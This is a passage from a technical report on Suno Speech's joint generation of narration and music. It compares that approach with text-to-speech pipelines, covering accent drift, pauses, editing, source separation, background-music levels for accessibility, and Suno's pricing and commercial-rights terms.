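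Training data could explain the ranking. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Accent Vector*, state that current TTS systems mainly model American-accented English because accented recordings are scarce. They get around the shortage by training a TTS system further on native speech in another language. If θ₀ stands for the system's original weights and θ_L for its weights after that training, they can generate accented English with

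θ = θ₀ + α(θ_L − θ₀),

where a larger α gives a stronger accent. They can also blend two accents. In such a system an accent is a matter of degree, so a voice can land partway between two of them.

If Speech has too few British examples, its British narrators should drift towards the most common accent, which is probably American, but Brody's narrators become Australian. This is possibly because most English and Australian speakers drop the "r" in "car", while most Americans pronounce it. A few shifted vowels could make an English narrator sound Australian, but sounding American would take more changes. Brody was also joking, so "Australia" may stand for any wrong accent.

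Poor labels could have a similar effect. *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) points out that many accents, such as American and Canadian, are easy to confuse. If Suno's training data included Australian recordings labelled "British", the model would have learned to associate that label with both accents.

Some commercial voices do handle these accents well. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) reports a listening study of synthetic voices from ElevenLabs and Speechify. Among voices whose accents listeners identified correctly, British voices scored an estimated 0.23 points higher for quality than American ones (standard error 0.17), and Australian voices scored 0.07 points higher (standard error 0.21). Neither difference is statistically significant. However, the comparison excludes the voices whose accents listeners got wrong, which are the most relevant ones here.

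Scarce or mislabelled data might explain a weak accent, but something else has to explain why it changes partway through. In an autoregressive model, small errors could accumulate, with one slightly Australian "day" making the next Australian vowel a little more likely. Suppose aₜ is the accent after t seconds, with 0 for British and 1 for Australian:

aₜ₊₁ = ρaₜ + eₜ.

Here eₜ is a random nudge, typically 0.05 in either direction, and ρ is the share of the existing deviation that remains after each second. If ρ is 1, nothing pulls the accent back, and the typical deviation after two minutes is 0.05 × √120, or about 0.55. If the description exerts a slight pull and ρ is 0.95, the deviation levels off at 0.05/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.16. These values are invented, but they show that a weak, constant pull toward the right accent can keep the drift much smaller. A narrator whose accent drifts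 and then returns would be consistent with a pull that is present but too weak.

TTS companies report more drift in longer recordings. ElevenLabs' *Troubleshooting* warns that a voice can switch accent or language during a single generation, especially a long one, and recommends staying under 800 to 900 characters, or about a minute of English. Wondercraft tells users to split very long lines because voices drift more in them. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS (Text-to-Speech) Review & Urgent Request for Commercial GA*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained about inconsistency in long narration, and one agreed that the model stopped working properly after the second chapter.

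None of this proves that errors accumulate, because a longer recording also has more opportunities to go wrong. If the accent had a constant 5% chance of slipping in any ten seconds, a two-minute recording would have a 46% chance of containing at least one slip (1 − 0.95¹²). If errors accumulated, the chance of a slip would rise as the recording went on, but none of these companies or users give figures for that. Xiang and colleagues did find that long readings got worse with length, but they counted wrong words, not accent slips.

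Drift may not be limited to models that work in sequence. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes speaker drift, a gradual change in who seems to be talking, as a common fault of diffusion-based TTS. Those models revise a whole segment together, so if they too drift, changes that accumulate from one token to the next can't be the full explanation. But Huang and colleagues don't measure how often drift happens. They call real cases rare and expensive to annotate, and they made artificial ones for their experiments.

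The remaining possibility is that Speech generates two minutes of audio as several shorter segments, each with a slightly different accent. But if it generated each segment from the description alone, the narrator would probably change too. Lin and colleagues asked each system for the same kind of voice many times and calculated a Vendi score, which roughly estimates how many distinct voices a set contains. Qwen3-TTS scored 16.6 for female voices and 28.1 for male voices. To keep one narrator, a segmented system would need to carry something over from one segment to the next, such as the last few seconds of audio.

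ElevenLabs recommends splitting long texts to reduce drift. That should work when every segment starts from the same fixed voice, as it can in ElevenLabs, where the user picks a particular voice. Splitting should make the accent less consistent when each segment has only a description of the voice to work from. The accent would then change suddenly at a join instead of gradually over several sentences.

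### Possible causes of long pauses

Real recordings provide a baseline for judging whether pauses run too long. In *Beyond Two-stage Diffusion TTS* (2026), they averaged 6.26 seconds, including 0.45 seconds (7.2%) of silence. At that rate, a two-minute reading would contain under nine seconds of silence. A story should have more, because the paper's short clips contain few breaks between sentences.

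Suno Speech may have no module that sets the length of a pause in advance. At each step, a token model either continues the silence or starts the next word. At 12.5 tokens a second, a 10% chance of starting the next word at each step would give an average pause of ten tokens, or 0.8 seconds, and about 7% of pauses (0.9²⁵) would last longer than two seconds. If the chance fell to 5%, the average pause would double to 1.6 seconds, but the share longer than two seconds would rise to 28%. A small error in the model's probabilities can therefore produce many more long pauses.

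*Beyond Two-stage Diffusion TTS* compares where two kinds of model add time when reading at 0.75 times normal speed. The results averaged 7.37 seconds. Grad-TTS, which assigns a duration to every sound first, stretched everything about evenly and left 0.47 seconds of silence. The new model, which can insert time as it generates, left 0.61 or 0.71 seconds, depending on the setting. Its word error rate was slightly lower, at 4.19% or 4.09% compared with 4.29% for Grad-TTS.

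A Speech user who asks for an "unhurried" narrator might get the extra time as pauses for the same reason, though flexible timing doesn't always produce long pauses. But 0.71 seconds spread over a whole clip is not much, and the developers present the added pauses as an improvement.

A modern generator could also allow explicit control of timing. *MAGIC-TTS* (2026) describes a model that accepts a duration and a following pause for each token of text. Most of those pauses are zero in fluent speech, and the developers had to keep the zeros from affecting the rest of the reading. They also trained the model to work when the user gives no timings.

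Punctuation is the main cue a user can give for pauses, but it controls them only loosely. *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025) used features of the text to predict pause lengths in three TTS systems. Punctuation mattered a great deal, but for SpeechT5, all the selected features explained only 30% of the variation in pause length. Punctuation can also affect the voice itself. Wondercraft suggests adding or changing commas and full stops to steady an unstable voice.

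*SwanVoice* (2026) suggests that pauses go wrong because developers often get their training transcripts from speech recognition software, which adds punctuation to make the text readable, not to mark where the speaker stopped. The model therefore trains on recordings in which speakers run through some full stops and pause where there are none. The paper argues for this explanation but doesn't test it. If it is right, models should leave out pauses as well as add extra ones, and both do happen. In *There are no pauses after punctuation (commas, periods)*, a user on Google's developer forum complained that a voice-only system ran everything together into a single, very fast sentence.

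Language Log's *What's (still) wrong with text-to-speech?*, from early 2026, compares AI and human readings of the same articles from *The Economist*. The AI voice repeated one high-then-falling pitch pattern in sentence after sentence, while the human reader varied it. The post argues that varying the pattern would be easy for software, but matching the variation to the style and argument of the text would be harder. Pauses pose the same problem, because a good reader has to know which ones matter. In the kettle poem, the silence should be longer after "Stay" than after "snow", though a full stop follows both.

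A very dramatic pause may sometimes be what the user requested. Suno's staff made "dramatic readings", and that description could lead a model to pause for longer. If so, Speech errs in the opposite direction to most of the systems that Lin and colleagues tested, which tended to sound neutral. When asked for angry, happy or sad speech, at least four of the seven systems did worse than chance on each emotion. Making speech more expressive can also introduce errors. ElevenLabs recommends leaving its style exaggeration setting at zero because, for some voices, higher values cause uneven speed, mispronunciations and extra sounds.

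Musical training data is the explanation most specific to Suno. Singers routinely stop for instrumental passages. Eight bars of four beats at 120 beats a minute last 16 seconds, which is an ordinary break in a song but far too long a pause in a bedtime story. TTS developers tend to discard recordings with so little speech, as Gong and colleagues did. In a mixed recording, several seconds of piano might fill the gap, and a joint model might continue the piano as readily as it continues a sentence.

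If the long pauses come from songs, the narrator should tend to resume on the beat. At 60 beats a minute, a word would start within a tenth of a second of a beat 20% of the time by chance. A much higher share would suggest that the music was setting the length of the pause. The test requires a steady pulse, so it would work better on a pep talk over drums than on a lullaby that slows and quickens.

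### Whether joint generation is to blame

Voice-only systems also drift and pause badly, so these faults in Speech are not in themselves evidence against joint generation, though joint generation could make them worse. ElevenLabs tells users to keep music and noise out of recordings used to clone a voice, because background sound can make the result less stable. An autoregressive joint model faces a similar problem throughout a recording, since its only record of the narrator's voice so far has music mixed into it. This mechanism is plausible, but ElevenLabs is advising on a different kind of system and gives no figures.

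The cleanest test would train two models with the same architecture on the same speech, one on the voices alone and the other on those voices with music added. Researchers would give both models the same scripts and descriptions and compare how often their accents drifted. A further experiment would add songs to the second model's training data to show whether sung material lengthens the pauses. Only Suno could run these tests. The comparison between *Dasheng AudioGen* and a pipeline, described earlier, doesn't answer these questions because it measured wrong words and overall quality, and its clips lasted only ten seconds.

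Users can run a weaker test, the one suggested earlier for reading speed, in which only the music description changes. Suppose the accent drifts in 10% of recordings with sparse piano and 30% with drums. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of recordings needed for each kind of music is about

n = 7.84 × [(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.7)] / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59.

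A difference would show that the choice of music affects the voice, but users would need a voice-only version of Speech to test whether it would drift less.

### Measuring a two-minute track

To check whether a British narrator's accent drifted during a two-minute Speech recording, a user would first isolate the voice with source separation. Suno advertises its improved stems as "free from artifacts", but some music may remain.

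The user then cuts the voice into twelve ten-second windows. An accent classifier estimates the probability of each accent in every window. A speaker encoder, a network that turns a voice into a list of numbers, checks whether the same person seems to be talking. The usual measure of similarity between window k and the first window is

sₖ = (eₖ · e₁) / (|eₖ| |e₁|),

where eₖ is the list of numbers for window k. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and lower if they differ.

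To time the pauses, the user runs forced alignment on the script and the isolated voice. If one word ends at 91.3 seconds and the next starts at 95.5, the gap is 4.2 seconds. The results might look like this, with all figures invented:

| Window (seconds) | British | Australian | Similarity to first window | Longest gap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 10–20 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
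| 20–30 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 30–40 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| 40–50 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 50–60 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 60–70 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.7 |
| 70–80 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| 80–90 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| 90–100 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| 100–110 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 110–120 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.9 |

Between 40 and 70 seconds, the accent becomes Australian while speaker similarity stays above 0.9, so the accent seems to drift without the speaker changing. The drift builds over about 20 seconds, which is evidence against a sudden change at a join. If the gaps between words total 22 seconds, silence makes up 18% of the track. The fairest comparison is a timed human reading of the same script.

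The window from 90 to 100 seconds is harder to interpret. Its similarity drops to 0.78, but it also contains the longest pause, so the encoder received less speech and more leftover piano. Scoring the window again without the pause would give better evidence of whether the narrator changed.

Huang and colleagues tested a fixed cut-off for detecting drift on 128 clips. Half of the clips had drift, which they made by splicing or cross-fading recordings of different speakers. They divided each clip into three parts and reported drift if the similarity between neighbouring parts fell below 0.90. The rule scored 0.62 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Labelling every clip as drift would have scored 0.67. On the track in the table, the same cut-off would wrongly flag the window with the long pause and miss the Australian passage.

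Language models did better when Huang and colleagues gave them the similarity scores to interpret, with F1 scores from 0.73 to 0.91. But a switch between two speakers is a bigger change than a shift in one narrator's vowels. Comparing only neighbouring windows can also miss gradual drift, because each step is small, so the table compares every window with the first.

The choice of encoder matters too. Lin and colleagues tested eleven on sets of audiobook clips with between 6 and 240 speakers. They rejected three whose diversity scores barely changed with the number of speakers. None of the recordings had music underneath, so the eight that passed would still need testing on speech with music.

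Leftover music can raise or lower the similarity score. As a rough model, suppose the encoder's output is a weighted average of a voice part and an unrelated music part of equal size. If music makes up 10% of one window's output, its similarity to the clean voice is still 0.99. At 30% it falls to 0.92, and at 40% to 0.83, although the narrator hasn't changed. If the same piano remains in every window, it makes different voices look more alike. Two voices with a true similarity of 0.50 would score 0.58 if music made up 30% of both.

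Residue can also distort the other measurements. Separation may blur the vowels that an accent classifier relies on, and louder music would probably blur them more, so drums could appear to cause accent drift when there is none. In a pause, leftover piano may be mistaken for speech, which makes the pause look shorter. If the software removes the quiet end of a word along with the music, the pause looks longer.

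The user can estimate these errors with a control recording that mixes the separated music with a steady reading by a British person. The user separates the two again and scores the result in the same twelve windows. Any drift must come from the measurement, apart from what faint traces of the original narrator in the music stem might add.

People should also check the accents, preferably listeners who know them. *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* used 15 listeners from each accent's region, who rated from 1 to 5 how closely each recording matched the way local people speak English. For this track, British and Australian listeners could rate the windows in random order, without knowing which came from the middle.

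## What each approach makes easier or harder

When part of a finished recording is wrong, a producer using a TTS pipeline can usually replace that part and keep the rest. A Suno Speech user gets one track, and the only documented way to change any part of it is to regenerate the whole track.

### Five jobs compared

The table assumes that none of Suno's editing tools works on Speech recordings, which is uncertain.

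| Job | Pipeline: what the producer remakes | Pipeline: what stays | Speech: what the user remakes | Speech: what stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one mispronounced name | The sentences containing it | The other sentences and the music | The whole track | The rest of the script and both descriptions |
| Keep a narrator for ten episodes | Each new reading | The named voice and the theme music | Each reading and its music | The wording of the descriptions |
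| Replace the music | The music and the mix | The reading | The whole track | The script and the voice description |
| Translate the script | The reading and its timing | The music, after some trimming or extending | The whole track | Both descriptions |
| Make a one-off personal recording | Everything, in several steps | Nothing needs to | Everything, in one step | Nothing needs to |

Correcting a name is harder in a long recording than in a short one. Suppose a model reads each sentence acceptably 95% of the time. A take of the eight-sentence owl story would then be faultless 66% of the time (0.95⁸), so a Speech user would need about 1.5 takes on average. A five-minute story at the same pace has 100 sentences, and only 0.6% of takes would be faultless. The user would need about 169 takes on average, while a pipeline producer who redid only the bad sentences would need about 105 sentence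 readings in all.

If each take is charged at the same rate as a song request, 169 takes would use about 850 credits, a third of the monthly allowance on Suno's Pro plan. The user also has to like the music in the same take. If they liked it half the time, regardless of the reading, they would need twice as many takes. The 95% figure is invented, and listeners forgive small faults in a birthday message, but the calculation suggests that Speech is better suited to short pieces.

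A pipeline producer can keep the same narrator for ten episodes by reusing a named voice, such as the one in Google Cloud's example, while a Speech user has to pick the closest match by ear each time. Theme music is also harder to keep consistent in Speech because it generates new music each time, whereas a pipeline producer can reuse a file.

If Suno extended its Voices feature to Speech, someone could narrate a series in their own voice, but they couldn't register the lighthouse keeper's synthetic voice from the first episode, because Suno checks that a saved voice belongs to the user.

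A translation needs a new reading under either approach. With a pipeline, if the French version of the owl story lasts 28 seconds instead of 24, the producer needs 34 seconds of piano instead of 30, and can repeat a phrase or generate a longer piece. Choosing the voice takes more care. ElevenLabs recommends one trained on the target language, and its voice library can be filtered by language and accent, but keeping the same narrator may mean accepting a foreign accent. With Speech, the user would lose the original piano as well as the original reading, and Suno hasn't listed the supported languages. The only report of an attempt in Dutch, from Digimuziek, describes a poor result, but the attempt may not have taken place.

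Speech saves the most work on one-off recordings. With a pipeline, the user would have to choose a voice, find music, line the two up, set the levels and export the result. The user doesn't have to keep the same narrator for later recordings, and a strange pause may even make a one-off recording funnier. Brody compares these uses to the songs people already make on Suno for birthdays, weddings and inside jokes.

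Newer tools reduce that effort. Adobe (2026) puts separate generators for speech, music and sound effects in one studio, and the music generator fits a track to the length and mood of a video. A language model can also do the assembly, as in Audio-Oscar, which took a few minutes per scene. According to *Suno Guide*, Suno's V5.5 and earlier models took about 30 seconds to generate a song. Suno has not said how long Speech takes.

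### Changing part of a joint recording

A joint model doesn't have to start from scratch to correct a word. It can regenerate a short window and leave the audio on both sides alone. If the window runs from a to b, the model samples

y_new(a to b) ~ p(y(a to b) | y before a, y after b, corrected script, description).

Changing a word also changes the piano under it, but the new piano should connect smoothly with the piano before and after. This kind of edit is often called inpainting, after the repair of damaged patches in paintings.

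A corrected sentence that is longer or shorter than the original is harder to fit into a single mix of voice and music than into a pipeline's separate tracks. If the new sentence takes 0.3 seconds longer, a producer using a pipeline can move the later sentences by 0.3 seconds and leave the piano where it is. In a mix, moving the later sentences also moves their music. At 60 beats a minute, the rest of the piano would arrive almost a third of a beat late, unless the model fitted the correction into the original time or adjusted the music as well.

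Suno v6 already offers this kind of edit for songs, and *Suno Guide* also lists a Song Editor that lets paying subscribers replace a section. A version for Speech would remove much of the disadvantage in the first row of the table, but less of the disadvantage in the second, because the narrator would still have no name.

### Recovering a voice from the mix

Source separation takes a different route, estimating the voice and music as separate recordings. Many systems first divide the mix into a grid of cells, each covering a narrow band of frequencies for a few hundredths of a second. In each cell, the mix X is the sum of the voice V and the music M. A simple method multiplies X by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask:

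W = |V|² / (|V|² + |M|²).

If the voice has nine times as much energy as the piano in a cell, the mask is 0.9, so nearly everything in that cell is assigned to the voice. A cell with only piano gets a mask of 0. The software doesn't have V or M, so developers train a network on recordings with known stems to estimate the mask from X alone.

Errors occur in cells where the two sounds overlap. A vowel and a piano note each consist of a fundamental pitch and its overtones. If they share a frequency, the mask either keeps some of the piano or removes some of the vowel. The "sh" in "Hush" is mostly high-pitched noise, which a soft, low piano barely overlaps but a cymbal can cover. A listener may hear faint traces of music, dulled consonants, or a watery quality caused by the mask changing rapidly from one moment to the next.

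Researchers measure the damage as a ratio of wanted to unwanted energy, in decibels. Petermann, Wichern and colleagues (2022), in *The Cocktail Fork Problem*, built a dataset of speech mixed with music and sound effects and trained a network to separate all three. Their best model improved the ratio for speech by 11.2 dB, which cut unwanted energy relative to the voice by a factor of about 13. The model in *A Generalized Bandsplit Neural Network for Cinematic Audio Source Separation* (Watcharasupat, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recovered dialogue more accurately than an ideal mask of the kind described above, calculated from the true stems.

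Results like these suggest that software can extract a clear voice from narration over quiet piano. They don't show how well it would work on Suno Speech recordings, and the same score may be impossible to calculate for them. The score compares the extracted voice with a separate recording of the original voice, and a model that generates the mix directly doesn't produce one. Researchers could instead compare word error rates before and after separation, or ask listeners to rate the result.

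Small changes in level need less accurate separation than complete removal of the music. Let e be the error in the estimated voice, so that the software returns v + e for the voice and m − e for everything else. If the user multiplies the music by a gain g and adds the two together again, the result is

(v + e) + g(m − e) = v + gm + (1 − g)e.

Halving the music's level (g = 0.5) leaves half the error in the mix, because the other half cancels out. Removing the music (g = 0) or replacing it with a new piece leaves all of the error. If the music is replaced, traces of the old piano may also clash with the new key.

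The cancellation works only if the two stems add up to the original mix. *Suno Guide* cites a June 2025 forum discussion in which a user added Suno's stems together, subtracted them from the song and didn't get silence. The user inferred that Suno might be generating new stems instead of splitting the recording. That was one person's test, and Suno has since replaced its tools. Anyone who needs the original reading could repeat the test in a few minutes.

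### Whether Suno's tools work on Speech recordings

Suno hasn't confirmed that its stem or editing tools work on Speech. Suno's release notes describe stem separation, one-word edits and section edits in terms of songs and music, and the Speech entry mentions none of them.

Suno's editing tools might work on Speech recordings. *Suno Guide*, citing Suno's help pages, reports that an AI assistant connected to a Suno account can create Speech recordings and split stems, but it lists these separately and doesn't say whether the assistant can split a Speech recording into stems. Suno Studio can also open audio from the user's Suno library, though Suno doesn't specify in its notes whether this includes Speech.

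Users who can download the recording can try to separate the voice from the music afterward. They could upload the track to Suno, which accepts audio files. Suno already extracts the vocal when someone sets up a singing voice from a file that contains music, so its software can separate at least some uploaded recordings. Separation programs from other companies would also work, since a finished mix is an ordinary sound file.

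Once the voice was separate from the music, a Premier subscriber could finish the mix in Studio. It has automation, which changes a level over time, and sidechain compression, the usual tool for ducking (lowering the music during speech). But the user would then be doing the mixing that Speech was supposed to make unnecessary.

Studio also lets users combine the two approaches. A user could make and correct the narration with a TTS tool, upload it, and have Suno generate an accompaniment, keeping the voice and music as separate stems. Suno designed the feature for songs, and it may not work well with narration that has no beat, although an October update was meant to make Studio handle clips without a steady rhythm more smoothly.

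### Music under speech and the people listening

An editable music level is useful because listeners disagree about how loud the music should be. Torcoli, Freke-Morin and colleagues (2019), in *Preferred Levels for Background Ducking to Produce Esthetically Pleasing TV Audio with Clear Speech*, had 22 people with normal hearing choose the difference in loudness between a commentary and its background. Preferences varied widely from person to person, and on average non-experts wanted the background 4 loudness units (equivalent to 4 decibels) quieter than audio experts did.

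The researchers recommend keeping music at least 10 LU below a commentary. In inclusionAI's ten demonstrations of speech over music, the music is only 5 dB below the speech. The piano in the owl story is 18 dB below the narrator, well within the recommendation. Suno hasn't published a typical music level for Speech.

The 4 LU gap is a reason for caution about mixing by ear. A producer who knows the script can follow it under louder music than a new listener can, and so may set the music too loud. A model could learn to do the same if it were trained on professionally mixed programmes, or on ratings from people who could see the words.

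The kind of music behind speech, as well as its volume, affects how easily people can follow the words. In *Hearing Speech in Music* (2011), Ekström and Borg played one piano composition at different speeds and in different octaves, always at an equivalent level of 50 dBA. They measured the quietest speech that 15 people with normal hearing and 14 with moderate hearing loss could just follow over the music. Fast playing in a low octave interfered most, and slow playing in a high octave interfered least. The piano interfered less than steady noise with the same frequency balance as speech, probably because listeners could hear words in the gaps between notes.

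A user who asks Suno for a bedtime story over slow, high-pitched, sparse piano should get something that is easy to follow as well as soothing. The participants with hearing loss needed louder speech than the others, and changing the music made less difference to them. A grandparent with hearing loss might therefore struggle to follow a mix that the person who made it found clear, and gentler music would help only a little.

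Background music can also reduce how much listeners learn, even when they can hear every word. In *A Coherence Effect in Multimedia Learning* (2000), Moreno and Mayer showed students a narrated animation about how lightning forms and, in another experiment, one about how car brakes work. Different groups heard the narration with background music, sound effects, both or neither. The groups with music did worse on tests of what they remembered and whether they could apply it to new problems. Moreno and Mayer think the extra sounds compete with the narration for limited working memory.

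The music in those experiments was added to lessons and was unrelated to their content. A score that became quiet at the important words might do less harm, but nobody has tested that with Speech. The results also don't carry over easily to poems or meditations, where remembering facts isn't the aim. They are a better guide for training videos, so a producer might reasonably leave music out of those.

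### The 20 dB rule for accessible audio

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, published by the standards body W3C, include a rule for this situation. Success criterion 1.4.7, *Low or No Background Audio*, applies to prerecorded audio that consists mainly of speech in the foreground. It excludes singing and rapping, as well as audio logos and the spoken puzzles that websites use to detect bots. A recording passes if it meets any one of three conditions:

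- it has no background sound;
- listeners can turn the background sound off;
- the background is at least 20 dB quieter than the speech, apart from occasional sounds that last only a second or two.

According to W3C, background audio 20 dB below the speech sounds about a quarter as loud. The 20 dB criterion belongs to level AAA, the strictest of three, which W3C advises against requiring for entire websites. It matters most to publishers who choose to meet it, such as a charity that records information for people with hearing loss, and can be ignored by someone sending a voice clip to a friend.

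The owl story narrowly fails at 18 dB. A pipeline producer can fix that by lowering the music's gain from 0.126 to 0.1, without generating any new audio. The producer can also set the gain to zero and export a version without the piano, or publish the two stems in a web player with a button that mutes the music.

A Speech user can only ask for "very quiet piano" and then measure whether the piano is at least 20 dB quieter than the voice. A second version without music, if Speech can make one, would be a different reading, so a listener couldn't switch between the two mid-sentence. A publisher could still offer both, because the guidelines accept an alternative version that contains the same information.

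Imperfect separation could be good enough here. Suppose the music in a Speech recording is 10 dB below the narrator, and the separated voice still contains 5% of the music's amplitude. The leftover music is 26 dB below its old level (20 log₁₀ 0.05), so it is 36 dB below the narrator and easily passes the 20 dB test. The test doesn't measure dulled consonants, however, so a voice that passes may still sound unclear.

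### Whether voice and music fit better

Brody calls a Speech recording "cohesive", and Digimuziek repeats the idea that the narrator and the music already match. They could match in level, mood or timing. In an ordinary mix, ducking can balance the levels, and a good description or careful choice of music can match much of the mood. Joint generation should have its clearest advantage in timing, such as when the narrator waits for a musical phrase to end or the piano stops on a word. A producer using a pipeline can create those moments by hand, but each one takes work.

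No published listening test covers Suno Speech. The two closest comparisons, described earlier, had opposite results. In one, listeners preferred the joint model Dasheng AudioGen to a simple pipeline, but in the other they preferred Audio-Oscar, a pipeline that checks its own mix, to the single model Any2Speech.

Joint generation may work better than a careless mix but worse than a competent one, which would explain the results of the two tests. The tests aren't enough to confirm this, because they used different models for the voices and other sounds as well as different mixing methods. Both also covered general scenes with effects such as footsteps or rain, so listeners' judgments may have little to do with the music.

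A swap test would isolate the claimed benefit. Researchers would take a joint model that produces separate stems and generate the same script and descriptions many times. They would then play each reading twice, once with its own music and once with the music from another take, at matched levels. If listeners couldn't pick the original pairing more than half the time, the model's word-by-word coordination would be adding nothing they could hear. Detecting a success rate of 60% instead of 50%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, would take about

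n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 194 judgements.

Only Suno could run a clean version of this test on Speech, and only if Speech has separate voice and music stems internally. Outsiders would have to extract the stems from the mixed audio, and traces of the original piano left in the voice could reveal which pairing was the original.

### Cost, downloads and commercial use

Suno hasn't confirmed that its credit prices and download limits for songs apply to Speech. The figures below are for songs, as *Suno Guide* recorded them from Suno's pages on 25 November 2026.

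| Plan | Price a month | Song credits | Song downloads a month | Stem separation | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 50 a day | Trial downloads only | No | No |
| Pro | $10 | 2,500 a month | 20 | Yes | Downloaded songs only |
| Premier | $30 | 10,000 a month | 60 | Yes, with more instruments | Downloaded songs only |
| Platinum | $120 | 15,000 a month | 120 | Yes, with more instruments | Downloaded songs only |

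For someone who publishes recordings, the download limit may matter more than the credits. A Pro subscriber can make 250 two-version requests a month but download only 20 songs. A subscriber who uses every download pays $0.50 for each on Pro or Premier and $1 on Platinum. Ten episodes would use half of a Pro subscriber's monthly allowance if the subscriber caught every mistake before downloading.

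These download limits took effect on 3 September; in August 2026, Music Business Worldwide reported that Pro and Premier subscribers had no cap. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song and its stems count as one download whatever the format, and downloading the song again is free. Users who reach their limit can buy more downloads. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* exempts Premier subscribers who work in Studio, but this would help a Speech user only if Studio accepts Speech recordings.

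Free users can download less. Accounts opened before 3 September have up to seven trial downloads for life, and newer accounts get only an occasional one, according to a help page edited on 25 November. Suno doesn't limit listening or sharing by link, so if it treats Speech recordings like songs, a parent can play a bedtime story in the app or send a grandparent the link without downloading anything. Digimuziek shared its Dutch example through such a link.

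Commercial rights also changed on 3 September 2026. Suno's *Start making music for free*, a plans page from the V5.5 period, promised paying subscribers commercial rights to new songs they made. Under the terms that took effect that day, subscribers must also download a song through an approved channel to get those rights. The rule, as quoted in *Suno Guide*, refers to "Output" rather than songs, so it would naturally cover a Speech recording, even though Suno's download pages discuss only songs.

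Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* points out that Suno's clause transferring rights in the output to the user lists Pro and Premier but not Platinum, the most expensive plan. Suno may have forgotten to update the clause when it added Platinum, but a business should ask who owns a recording before building an advertising campaign on it.

A producer using a pipeline has at least two sets of terms to check, one for the voice and one for the music. In August 2026, Adobe described the output of its music generator as safe for commercial use and universally licensed, but its speech tool also offers voices from ElevenLabs, whose terms may differ. The producer can replace either part if its licence is unsuitable, whereas a rights problem with a Suno Speech recording affects both the voice and the music.

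Neither approach guarantees copyright in the result. *Suno Guide* cites a January 2025 US Copyright Office report, which concluded that prompts alone aren't enough for protection but that a human-written work can qualify if it remains perceptible in the output. A person who gives their own poem to Speech or a TTS system may therefore have a claim to the words, while someone who gives Speech only an idea has a much weaker claim.
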